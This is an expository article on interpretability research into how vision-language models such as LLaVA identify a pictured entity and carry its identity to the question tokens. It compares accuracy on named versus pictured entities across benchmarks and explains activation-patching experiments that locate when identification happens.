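# How the identity of a pictured entity reaches the query tokens of a vision-language model

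## How images enter a language model and how the model recalls facts

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input, so it can answer a question about a photograph in text. Some questions can be answered from the picture alone, such as how many people are standing in it, but others require a fact that the picture doesn't contain. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the actor Robin Williams as an example. A user can ask in words who Robin Williams's spouse is, or can supply a photograph of Williams and ask for the spouse of the subject of the image. Both questions have the same answer and depend on the same stored fact. With the photograph, however, the model has to identify the subject internally, without first writing the name down, before it can use that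 fact.

Researchers call Williams an entity, meaning one particular person, landmark, painting or brand. An entity's identity is which one it is. Cohen and colleagues found that models answer less accurately about pictured entities than about named ones, even when they can name the entity in the picture. That finding led researchers to ask where in the network the identity first becomes usable, how it gets from the image to the question, and why this happens early in some models and late in others. To understand their experiments, readers need to know a little about how a picture enters a language model and how a language model recalls facts without a picture.

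### From a photograph to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, is old by current standards, but researchers still commonly study it because its simple construction makes experiments easy to control. It consists of a vision encoder *g*, a projector *W* and a language model *f*.

The encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. It takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. Each patch becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through 24 layers that mix information across patches. For a photograph X_v, the encoder g outputs Z_v = g(X_v).

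The projector converts each of these vectors to the size that the language model works with:

H_v = W · Z_v = W · g(X_v)

The first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used a single matrix for W. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, which improved multimodal performance according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). W in the formula therefore now stands for a function, not strictly a matrix. The vectors in H_v are the image tokens.

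The model splits the question into words and word fragments and looks up a vector for each, which gives the query tokens, H_t. It then joins the image vectors, H_v, and the query tokens into one sequence, [H_v, H_t], and processes that sequence much as it would a passage of text. The name "Robin Williams" doesn't appear in the sequence, which contains 576 vectors covering the face, the clothes and the background, followed by a question that refers to him only as "the subject of this image".

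### Hidden states, attention and MLPs

The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, a count that *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives along with the encoder's 24. After every layer the model holds one vector at each position of the sequence, the hidden state. Write h(i, ℓ) for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ. Leaving out some normalisation, each layer computes

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

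where a is the contribution of attention and m that of a component called the MLP. Both are additions to what was already there, so information written in an early layer can persist into late ones.

Attention draws on other positions. Each layer has a number of attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the positions that position i may attend to. The head transforms the previous layer's hidden states at those positions and adds them up in proportion to the weights. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and contracts the result:

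m(i, ℓ) = W_F · σ(W_I · (a(i, ℓ) + h(i, ℓ−1)))

Researchers often describe the MLP as a key-value memory. A vector that matches a pattern stored in W_I activates a corresponding output stored in W_F, so a vector that encodes Robin Williams may retrieve facts about him. After the last layer, an output layer turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token using these probabilities.

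Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Information about Williams can therefore leave the image tokens only through attention, and much of the later evidence depends on this fact.

Attention also runs in only one direction. Each position can attend to itself and to earlier positions but not to later ones, because a mask sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero. When the image comes before the question, every query token can attend to all the image tokens, but no image token can attend to the question. The hidden states at the image positions, and any identification that happens there, are therefore the same whether the user asks about the subject's spouse or the colour of his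 tie.

Not every model or prompt follows this order. During training, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question. When the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to it. PaliGemma, a small model from Google, has no mask over the image and the prompt. *PaliGemma* (2024) explains that this lets image tokens "lookahead" at the task. Gemma 3, which appears in several of the later experiments, lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, but not to a question that comes after the image.

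### Adapter, native and cross-attention models

LLaVA is an adapter model, which joins an existing vision encoder to an existing language model through a small projector. Liu and colleagues trained it in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector W, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images, with the encoder still frozen. For LLaVA-1.5, training took about 26 hours on eight GPUs. The language model had therefore learned its facts from text before it received any images, and it had little opportunity to reorganise them afterwards. Some adapter models have more opportunity. The multimodal training of Qwen2.5-VL, which Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) also class as an adapter model in *Too Late to Recall*, used more than four trillion tokens.

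Native models, as Venhoff and colleagues define them, train on images and text together from the beginning. Their examples include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3. Despite the name, Gemma 3 has a separate vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a version of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, with about 400 million parameters, and says the developers kept it frozen throughout training. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder divides the image into 4,096 patches, and a pooling step reduces these to 256 image tokens. Gemma 3's architecture is much like LLaVA's, but the pre-training data for its language model, 12 trillion tokens for the 12-billion-parameter version, included images.

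Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls the family natively multimodal, yet all but one of the models have a frozen vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter model has no encoder, so a single matrix projects raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model, whose layers must do all of the recognition. The loss from omitting the encoder seems moderate. On a measure of how much an image informs the accompanying text, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports 0.53 to 0.76 nats (a unit of information) for this model, 0.65 to 0.82 for a group of models with encoders, and 0.19 for LLaVA-1.5.

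Cross-attention models add extra attention layers to the language model, through which text positions attend to the vision encoder's output, instead of putting image tokens into the sequence. Flamingo is the best-known early example, and Llama 3.2 Vision is the one that Venhoff and colleagues tested. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, treats cross-attention as a separate way of conditioning a language model on an image, alongside placing visual vectors in front of the text. In an adapter model, the language model's MLPs process the image tokens at every layer and could in principle retrieve facts about Williams there, whereas in a cross-attention model they process only text positions and can retrieve such facts only after the identity has reached the text. Experimenters also can't copy or freeze hidden states at image positions in a cross-attention model, because the sequence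 has none.

### How a language model recalls a fact about a named subject

The best-known account of recall from text comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and ran each prompt three times. The first run was normal, and they saved every hidden state. In the second, corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, so that the model could no longer reliably identify the subject. In the third, restored run, they kept the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one position and one layer, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

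Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that position, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, and there attention mattered more. They concluded that MLPs retrieve the subject's stored properties while the model processes its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

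Geva and colleagues asked how the model then picks one property out of many. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and found that the models do this in three steps.

1. Early MLPs enrich the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues passed the hidden state at this token through the output layer, took the 50 words it most favoured, and counted how many came up in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL" and "quarterback". Cancelling ten consecutive layers of early MLPs cut the share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 percent.
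2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position. Preventing the last position from attending to the words outside the subject's name reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect came at earlier layers than the corresponding effect for the subject.
3. Attention in the middle and upper layers extracts the answer from the enriched subject. Blocking access to the subject's name at these layers reduced the probability by up to 60 percent. In 68 percent of prompts, the attention output at the last position already had the final answer as its top word in at least one layer.

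Attention does more than copy the answer from the enriched hidden state. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th there among all the words in the vocabulary, so attention has to use the relation to promote it over many others. Extraction also depends on the enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave attention the subject's hidden states from earlier layers, before the MLPs had enriched them, successful extractions fell by as much as half. This dependence matters most for pictures, because it implies that a subject whose identity forms after the early MLPs have run may never be enriched.

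This sequence is the factual-recall circuit that the later studies refer to, and Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) still take it as their starting point in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*. "Early" is a loose term. Meng and colleagues place the decisive MLPs in the middle layers and Geva and colleagues in the early ones, although layer 15 of 48 is about a third of the way up whichever term is used. The roles of MLPs and attention also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but finds that in Qwen-based models the facts are concentrated more in attention. Venhoff and colleagues, however, found that early-layer MLPs and attention both help process the entity's name in every language model they tested. The position and rough depth of recall therefore seem to hold across more models than the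 claim that MLPs alone perform it.

### Why a question with two steps can fail

A question about a pictured entity resembles a kind of text question that language models find hard. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model must work out that the performer is John Lennon, whom the prompt does not name, and then that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 such questions and looked inside six models to find when the unnamed middle entity emerges. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe in words the entity that state encodes.

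In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the middle entity (such as John Lennon) could be decoded at the last token of the entity named in the question (such as "Imagine") in 49 percent of the questions that the model answered correctly. It first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last token of the prompt around layer 17. Between those layers, attention carried information about the middle entity to the end of the prompt.

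This order suggests how the process can fail. A model runs through its layers once, from the bottom up. Suppose the layers that hold facts about Lennon are in the lower part of the network, but the model identifies Lennon only in the upper part. The lower layers have already run on a vector that did not yet encode him, and the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife. The model would then fail the combined question even though it can answer each half on its own. Biran and colleagues selected such failures for study.

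Their direct evidence on timing is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the middle entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average in the failures and at layer 8.9 in the successes, as the explanation predicts. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures. An intervention provides more convincing support. Copying a later hidden state back into an earlier layer produced the right answer for up to 66 percent of the failed questions when the experimenters could choose the best pair of layers for each question.

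Cohen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the photograph of Williams, arguing that the model must first identify the subject and then extract the fact, with a fixed number of layers for both. The analogy is good, but it leaves two questions open. The first is when the identity becomes available. CLIP has already processed the picture through 24 layers of its own before the language model begins, so the identity could in principle be ready on arrival, whereas the language model always has to work out who "the performer of Imagine" is. The second is where enrichment happens, since a photograph has no last token of a name for the MLPs to enrich. They might enrich the image tokens, in which case the last position could draw the spouse directly from there. Or attention might first carry the identity to a query token such as "subject", which the MLPs would then enrich. The recall circuit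 for text does not show which of these happens in a VLM.

### Present, transferred and used

Claims that a model "recognises" a pictured entity at a certain layer can mean several things. They can mean that the identity is present at the image positions, where the hidden states contain enough information to tell Williams from other people. They can mean that the identity has been transferred, so that the hidden states at the query tokens contain it too. Or they can mean that the model uses the identity, so that its answer depends on it. None of these guarantees the next. A classifier trained on hidden states may extract information that no later layer uses, and information may reach the query tokens too late to affect the answer.

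Cohen and colleagues report two observations that show why the distinction is needed. For some entities, the image tokens carried enough information in the first few layers for the model to name the entity, but the model's disadvantage on factual questions was no smaller for these entities than for others. They suggest that the identity was present but did not reach the query tokens early enough. They also noticed that when asked for a pictured person's spouse, parent or child, a model often answers with the name of the person in the picture. In that case the identity has plainly reached the output, but the model has not recalled the related fact.

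Identity here means the specific individual pictured. A model that represents the photograph only as "a smiling man" has identified a category, which is not enough to recall who the man's spouse is. Cohen and colleagues therefore first ask the model to name the subject, and ask factual questions only about the entities it names correctly. Even so, the model can sometimes answer from a category alone. In one of their examples, a player wears the French national team's shirt, and the model can guess that he speaks French without knowing who he is.

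Experiments that don't test for individuals are harder to interpret. To find the layer at which entity representations emerge, Venhoff and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish 50 classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by kind of object. The classifiers used the hidden states of the question, averaged over its tokens. A high score at some layer therefore shows that the category has reached the query tokens by that point, but not that the hidden states there distinguish one man's face from another's. Even where the score is low, the image tokens may already encode the category.

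## How well models answer about named and pictured entities

To measure how much accuracy a model loses when a photograph replaces a name, researchers ask for the same facts both ways and compare the scores. Most find a loss, but it ranges from almost nothing to half of the correct answers, partly because researchers choose their questions differently.

### The same fact asked both ways

Cohen and colleagues built the PopVQA dataset for this comparison. It contains 15,395 entity-image pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose entities whose pages get many views, so that models would be likely to know them. Celebrities make up 63.6 percent of the entities, landmarks 18 percent, famous paintings 14.6 percent and brand logos 3.8 percent.

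Each entity has at least two questions. Wikidata stores facts as triplets, such as (Robin Williams, spouse, Marsha Garces), and a template turns each triplet into a named and a pictured version of the same question. Cohen and colleagues dropped questions that a model can answer directly from the picture, such as those about eye colour.

Each model's score is the share of questions it answered correctly about an entity, averaged over the entities it could name from their images.

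| Model | Entities it could name | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from image | Points lost | Share of text accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.7 | 39% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16.3 | 43% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 17.6 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12.1 | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4.3 | 9% |

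LLaVA-MORE-8B follows the LLaVA design with a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Qwen2-VL is an open model with a different architecture and training scheme. All five models scored lower when the entity was pictured than when it was named. Even Qwen2-VL's 4.3-point drop was statistically significant in a test that compares the two scores entity by entity (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁹).

Cohen and colleagues attribute the 34-billion-parameter model's smaller loss to its greater depth, and Qwen2-VL's to modern training, which also updates the vision encoder. Both explanations are plausible, but these models differ from LLaVA-1.5-7B in several ways at once, so the table can't confirm either.

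### Each model against a language model alone

Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 VLMs slightly differently. They took images from a collection of Wikipedia pictures and had GPT-4.1 write a factual question about the main entity in each, producing a pool of 15,000 questions. They first asked each VLM to name the entity and discarded the question if the VLM failed. They continued until the VLM had answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. The prompt limited answers to five words, so the VLM had no room to write the entity's name before answering.

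For the text score, a language model received the entity's name with the question. For adapter and cross-attention models, this was the text-only model from which the VLM was built. Native models have no such predecessor, so they served as their own baseline.

| Model | Type | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from image | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | −18 | −43.9% |
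| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | Adapter | 41% | 24% | −17 | −41.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | −11 | −36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | −16 | −36.4% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | −12 | −17.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | −5 | −12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | −2 | −6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | +4 | +8.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | −5 | −13.9% |
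| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75% | 71% | −4 | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | −4 | −5.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66% | 63% | −3 | −4.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 0 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0% |

Eleven of the 14 models scored lower when entities were pictured than when they were named, and the four LLaVA models lost the most. Larger models didn't reliably lose less. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost the same share of its score as the 7-billion-parameter version, and the larger Pixtral model lost a larger share than the smaller one.

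Venhoff and colleagues report the relative change, while Cohen and colleagues report percentage points, so their published figures look further apart than they are. In relative terms, LLaVA-1.5-7B was 39 percent less accurate on PopVQA when the entity was pictured rather than named, and 37 percent less accurate on the 14-model benchmark.

This agreement is informative because the baselines differ. Multimodal training changes the language model's weights, which can make it forget facts. Venhoff and colleagues compare the VLM with the original language model, so forgetting would add to the loss they measure. On PopVQA, the same VLM answers both versions of the question, so forgetting would lower both scores. If forgetting were a large part of the problem, the loss should be clearly bigger on the 14-model benchmark than on PopVQA, but it isn't for LLaVA-1.5-7B or LLaVA-MORE-8B. This evidence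 is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks use different questions.

Several gaps in the table are small, and it has no confidence intervals. If the text and image answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions would be

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 1,000 questions, the 95 percent margin (1.96 times SE) is between 3.7 and 4.4 points for every model in the table. Both sides answer the same questions, however, which usually narrows the margin. Let s be the share of questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right, and d the gap in accuracy. Then

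SE = √[(s − d²) / n]

By this formula, a gap of 4 points exceeds its margin if s is below about 42 percent, a gap of 3 points if s is below 23 percent, and a gap of 2 points if s is below 10 percent. The table doesn't give s, so the smaller gaps remain uncertain.

The seven losses of 5 points or more are therefore unlikely to be chance. The 4-point losses of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick are probably real, and the 4-point gain of Qwen2.5-VL-72B may be too. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 3-point loss is doubtful, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 2-point loss could easily be noise. Rounding to whole percentages could also shift each gap by up to a point.

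### What the recognition filter selects

Testing a model only on entities it can name removes recognition failures from the comparison, but it also changes what the comparison measures.

The filter can exclude most entities. LLaVA-1.5-7B named only 6 percent of those in PopVQA, and Qwen2-VL named 20 percent. The named entities also aren't representative. Logos make up 3.8 percent of the dataset but 37 percent of the entities that LLaVA-1.5-7B named (343 of 925), probably because a logo often includes the brand's name, which the model can read. Celebrities make up 64 percent of the dataset but only 32 percent of the named entities. This imbalance has little effect on the overall result here, because LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 16 points on logos, 20 on celebrities and 22 on landmarks.

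The set of questions also depends on the model being tested. Qwen2-VL answered questions on more than three times as many entities as LLaVA-1.5-7B, presumably including more obscure ones, so their losses aren't directly comparable. The same applies to the 14-model benchmark.

Venhoff and colleagues filtered out the roughly 24 percent of cases in which Pixtral-12B failed to name the entity, and examined 100 of these by hand. Most often the model gave a variant of the right name or a vaguer answer, such as "Jackson County" for City Point, Wisconsin. Wildly wrong answers, such as "European Union" for a hotel flying the EU flag, were rare. They found no bias towards any subject area. A bias towards famous entities is harder to rule out, because any naming test favours them.

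Stricter filters produce larger gaps. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on questions about landmarks, foods, and common animals and objects. They kept a question only if the model passed three tests:

1. It identified the entity in the image.
2. It answered correctly when it had both the image and the entity's name.
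3. It failed when an uninformative image, such as a black square or random noise, replaced the picture and the question didn't name the entity.

On the remaining questions, the models averaged 84.7 percent when they had the name and an uninformative image, and 42.1 percent when they had only the real image.

The second and third tests themselves widen this gap. Keeping only questions that the model answered correctly when given the name raises the text score, and dropping those that it could guess without a useful image lowers the image score. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Venhoff and colleagues selected questions this way. This selection may explain why Ashok and colleagues still found a wide gap for GPT-4o, which lost only 4 points in the 14-model benchmark. Their result is best read as showing that, with only the picture, a model fails more than half of the questions that it can answer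 when given the name and can't guess.

Most of the entities are categories, such as beetle or baklava, and only the landmarks are individuals. The widest gap came from a task that did not require recalling facts about an entity. When asked to add a handwritten digit to another number or multiply the two, the models were right 31 percent of the time, against 99 percent with the digit in text, even though they had identified every digit correctly. The difficulty seems to extend beyond factual recall to other tasks in which a model must identify something and then work with the result.

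### Answers that don't need the identity

A model may recognise an entity and still answer from something else in the picture. This is clearest for paintings. Qwen2-VL correctly answered 44.5 percent of questions about 382 paintings when given the image, but only 27.6 percent when given the title. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the image allowed better-informed guesses. A painting's style can indicate its period and often its country, whereas a title like *Girl in a Blue Dress*, a painting in PopVQA, could fit many pictures.

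These gains partly hide losses elsewhere. On celebrities, Qwen2-VL fell from 54.4 to 41.8 percent. Without the paintings, its average loss would be about 7 points instead of 4.3. Visual clues can also mislead a model. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model mistaking a football fan in a team shirt for a player.

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models often answer questions about a pictured entity without identifying it precisely. The study used the 1,257 test images from ViQuAE, a benchmark of factual questions about pictured entities, and added a second question to each image that asked only for the entity's name. Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, named the entity correctly in 41.6 percent of its attempts but answered the factual question correctly in 55.9 percent. Some of the difference is due to strict marking, which counted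 a name as wrong if it was vaguer than the reference. But the model must also have answered many factual questions from a rough idea of the entity or from hints in the question's wording.

One common safeguard is to blank out the image and discard any question that a model still answers correctly. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, did this with a white canvas, after removing yes/no and either/or questions. Together, the two steps removed 23 percent of their 6,300 questions from PopVQA and 52 percent of 4,400 questions about plants and animals. This check catches questions whose wording gives away the answer, but it misses those that can be answered from other clues in the picture, such as a footballer's shirt, because blanking the image removes the shirt along with the face.

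### Sorting the errors by cause

The two 2026 studies also tried to establish why models get these questions wrong, and at first sight they disagree.

Vo and colleagues tested four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in stages. To count as recognising a person, a model had to answer yes when asked whether the image showed that person, and no when asked about three other people. If it recognised the person but got a factual question about them wrong, they asked again with the name written into the question. They called the fact "unrecallable" if the model then answered correctly, meaning that it could supply the fact but hadn't done so from the picture, and "unknown" if the answer was still wrong.

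The best model answered 35 percent of the PopVQA questions correctly. The models failed the recognition test for 9 to 23 percent of the questions. For another 14 to 21 percent, they recognised the entity but answered correctly only when it was named (unrecallable facts). For about 37 percent, they recognised the entity but answered wrongly either way (unknown facts). Naming the entity therefore fixed roughly a third of the errors that models made after recognising it. Unknown facts accounted for 51 to 64 percent of the questions about plants and animals.

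Even that third may overstate how much the picture hurts performance. Only failed questions got a second attempt, and models would answer some of those correctly after any change of wording. The estimate also leaves out questions that a model answers correctly from the picture but would miss in text, which would offset these gains in a simple comparison of accuracies.

The recognition test is also lenient. The models passed it for 77 to 91 percent of the PopVQA questions, whereas Qwen2-VL named only 20 percent of the dataset's entities when Cohen and colleagues asked it directly. The models and samples differ, but the gap is large. The three alternatives for a celebrity were other celebrities chosen at random, and a model could reject many of them by sex or age without knowing who was pictured. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass while representing the entity too coarsely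 to answer the factual question. Some of the recall failures they report may therefore be recognition failures.

Min and colleagues studied four recent thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They used another model, GPT-6 Luna, to check the reasoning behind each wrong answer on ViQuAE for signs that the model had mistaken the entity for a different one. On average, this kind of mistake accounted for 76.3 percent of the errors. When the entity's name replaced the image, the models answered 84.9 percent of these questions correctly. In Vo and colleagues' results for PopVQA, by contrast, unrecognised entities account for at most about 31 percent of the errors.

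Differences between the studies help reconcile the two results. Min and colleagues judged recognition by whether a model came up with the name on its own, which is much harder than answering yes or no. Their models evidently knew most of the facts that ViQuAE asks for, whereas Vo and colleagues' models failed many PopVQA questions even when given the name. A thinking model can also write the name down and then recall the fact from text, which should reduce errors in recalling facts from the image (a later section covers the evidence). Which kind of error is more common depends on the model and the questions, and neither study establishes this for VLMs in general.

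Min and colleagues then asked what helps a thinking model recognise an entity. They noticed that successful reasoning often mentioned a distinctive detail that brings the entity to mind, which they call an entity-recall clue. In a painting of two bearded men, for example, a pair of keys points to Saint Peter. To test this, they took images from ViQuAE and PopVQA and had GPT-6.1 Sol, which was given the right answer, propose clues for each. They kept a clue only if it was visible in the image, didn't give the answer away and let GPT-6 Luna name the entity without the image.

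Min and colleagues used images that a model had identified in some but not all of its eight attempts, so it had the necessary knowledge. They took a line of reasoning that had ended in a wrong name, cut it just before the first wrong candidate, inserted a clue and let the model continue. The clue raised accuracy by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the image raised it by only 2.1. When inserted just after the wrong candidate, the clue still raised accuracy by 7.2 points, but the description did not improve it.

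Every model did better with the clue than with the description. But the selection process guaranteed that each clue could identify the entity in words alone. The experiment therefore shows that these models recover when someone points out the right detail, not that they recognise entities through such details unprompted.

Training results give some further support to the idea that weak recognition limits models' accuracy on factual questions. Min and colleagues rewarded two smaller Qwen3.5 models for mentioning clues while they practised naming entities. The models' accuracy in naming unfamiliar entities rose by 1.9 and 2.1 points, although a reward for correct answers alone already raised it by 1.2 points. Their accuracy on factual questions, which they had not practised, rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points.

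### Why accuracy can't locate the failure

Suppose a model names Robin Williams from his photograph but can't name his spouse. If the image comes before the question, the hidden states at the image tokens are the same for both questions, so they held enough information to identify him even when the model failed to name his spouse. But the model can name him as long as that information reaches the output by the last layer, so a correct name doesn't show whether the identity arrived early enough for the model to recall a fact about him.

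When a model is asked who a pictured person's spouse is and names the pictured person, Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the identity arrived too late for the model to do more than repeat it. But the model would make the same mistake if it treated the question as a request to identify the person.

To study timing inside a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, Ashok and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice and tracked the chosen option's probability across layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate hidden states. When the model answered correctly, the probability began to rise earlier, and layers 15 to 25 contributed most. Answers that gained most of their probability after layer 25 were often wrong. Identifying the entity late would produce this pattern, but so might anything else that made the model less certain.

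They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the final token's hidden state at layer 20 whether the model would fail. The probe was right 93 to 99 percent of the time on their four datasets, where always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 53 to 81 percent of the time. On OKVQA, a benchmark of more varied questions about photographs, it was right only 64 percent of the time, against 60 percent for a method based on the model's confidence in its answer. Each factual question appeared with five different images, so unless all five were kept on the same side of the split between training and test data, the high scores may partly reflect the probe having learned which questions are hard.

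Vo and colleagues trained similar classifiers on hidden states and scored them by average precision, where the score for random guessing equals the share of positive cases. For entities that the model recognised, the best classifier scored 62.7 at predicting a correct answer, against 29.6 for guessing. It scored 53.5 at separating unrecallable facts from unknown ones, against 49.8 for guessing, so the hidden states were much better for predicting whether an answer would be wrong than for predicting the reason.

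The drop from 45.3 to 27.6 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B could therefore occur because the model identifies the entity late, because the identity reaches the query tokens late, or because it arrives in time but too weakly for the model to use. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have to intervene on the hidden states or the attention at particular layers.

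## Replacing and freezing the image's hidden states

Activation patching is a way to test whether a model's answer depends on particular hidden states. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. The restored run in Meng and colleagues' experiment was one version, in which noise made the two inputs differ. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates a version with two ordinary prompts:

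1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves the hidden states.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. The model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position the experimenter substitutes the hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the substituted state carried enough information to change it. If it stays "Rome", the deciding information was elsewhere at that layer. Repeating the third run at every layer and position shows where the information is as the model works through the prompt.

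### Switching the photograph partway through

Cohen and colleagues applied this to pictured entities. They asked a model to name the subject of a photograph (the original entity) and, in a separate run, the subject of another photograph (the injected entity). They then repeated the original run, and at one layer ℓ they replaced the hidden states at all the image positions:

h(i, ℓ) ← h̃(i, ℓ) for every image position i

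Here h̃ stands for the hidden states from the injected entity's run. The query tokens kept the hidden states they had built up by then.

In LLaVA, the image tokens can't attend to the question that follows them, so after the replacement their hidden states are identical to those in the injected entity's run. The patch therefore has the same effect as switching the photograph at layer ℓ, so the query tokens can attend to the original entity's image tokens below that layer and to the injected entity's from that layer upward.

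Suppose the original photograph shows the basketball player LeBron James, the injected image is the Spotify logo, and the switch happens at layer 14. The query tokens have had 13 layers to take in information about James, but LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "Spotify". When Cohen and colleagues paired entities of different types, the model named the injected entity in 100 percent of cases at every switch layer up to 14.

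As the switch moves to later layers, the models name the original entity more often. The crossover is the layer at which the two names are equally common in the answers. The change is sudden in LLaVA-1.5-7B and gradual in LLaVA-MORE with CLIP. When the switch comes after layer 25, the models reliably name the original entity. The table gives each model's crossover, how many of its 32 layers remain after the crossover, and the share of text accuracy that the model lost on PopVQA.

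| Model | Crossover layer | Layers remaining | Share of text accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | about 17 | 15 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | about 20 | 12 | 39% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | about 24 | 8 | 43% |

### What the crossover can and can't date

Suppose the switch to the Spotify logo happens at layer 26 and the model still answers "LeBron James". The image positions no longer hold anything about James, so the information the model needed must already have left them. Any identification at the image positions must therefore have happened by layer 26, so Cohen and colleagues treat the crossover as an upper bound on the depth of identification.

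The crossover is an upper bound only for the typical entity, because at that point the model still outputs the injected name as often as the original one. The bound also doesn't cover processing at later positions. Attention could copy details of James's face to those positions, and the model could identify him there after the crossover.

The crossover doesn't establish a lower bound on how early the image tokens encode James's identity or the query tokens receive it. The image tokens might encode it from the first layer, with the model reading it only around layer 20, or the query tokens might even receive it early. When the model answers "Spotify" after a switch at layer 14, the query tokens may have held nothing decisive about James before the switch, or they may have held his identity but the logo's later contribution outweighed it.

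Cohen and colleagues give two accounts of what happens before the crossover, both consistent with the LeBron James result. In the parallel account, the query tokens take in information from the image over many layers while the model is still identifying the entity, and the information they take in later has more influence. In the sequential account, the model finishes identifying the entity just after the middle of the network and has only the remaining layers to recall facts.

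If late identification causes the loss of accuracy on factual questions, as the sequential account holds, a model with more layers left after its crossover should lose less. The three models don't follow this pattern. LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP has 15 layers left and loses the largest share of its text accuracy, while the version with CLIP has eight left and loses slightly less. But three models are too few to rule out the account, especially as each answered questions about a different set of entities.

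### Freezing the image tokens

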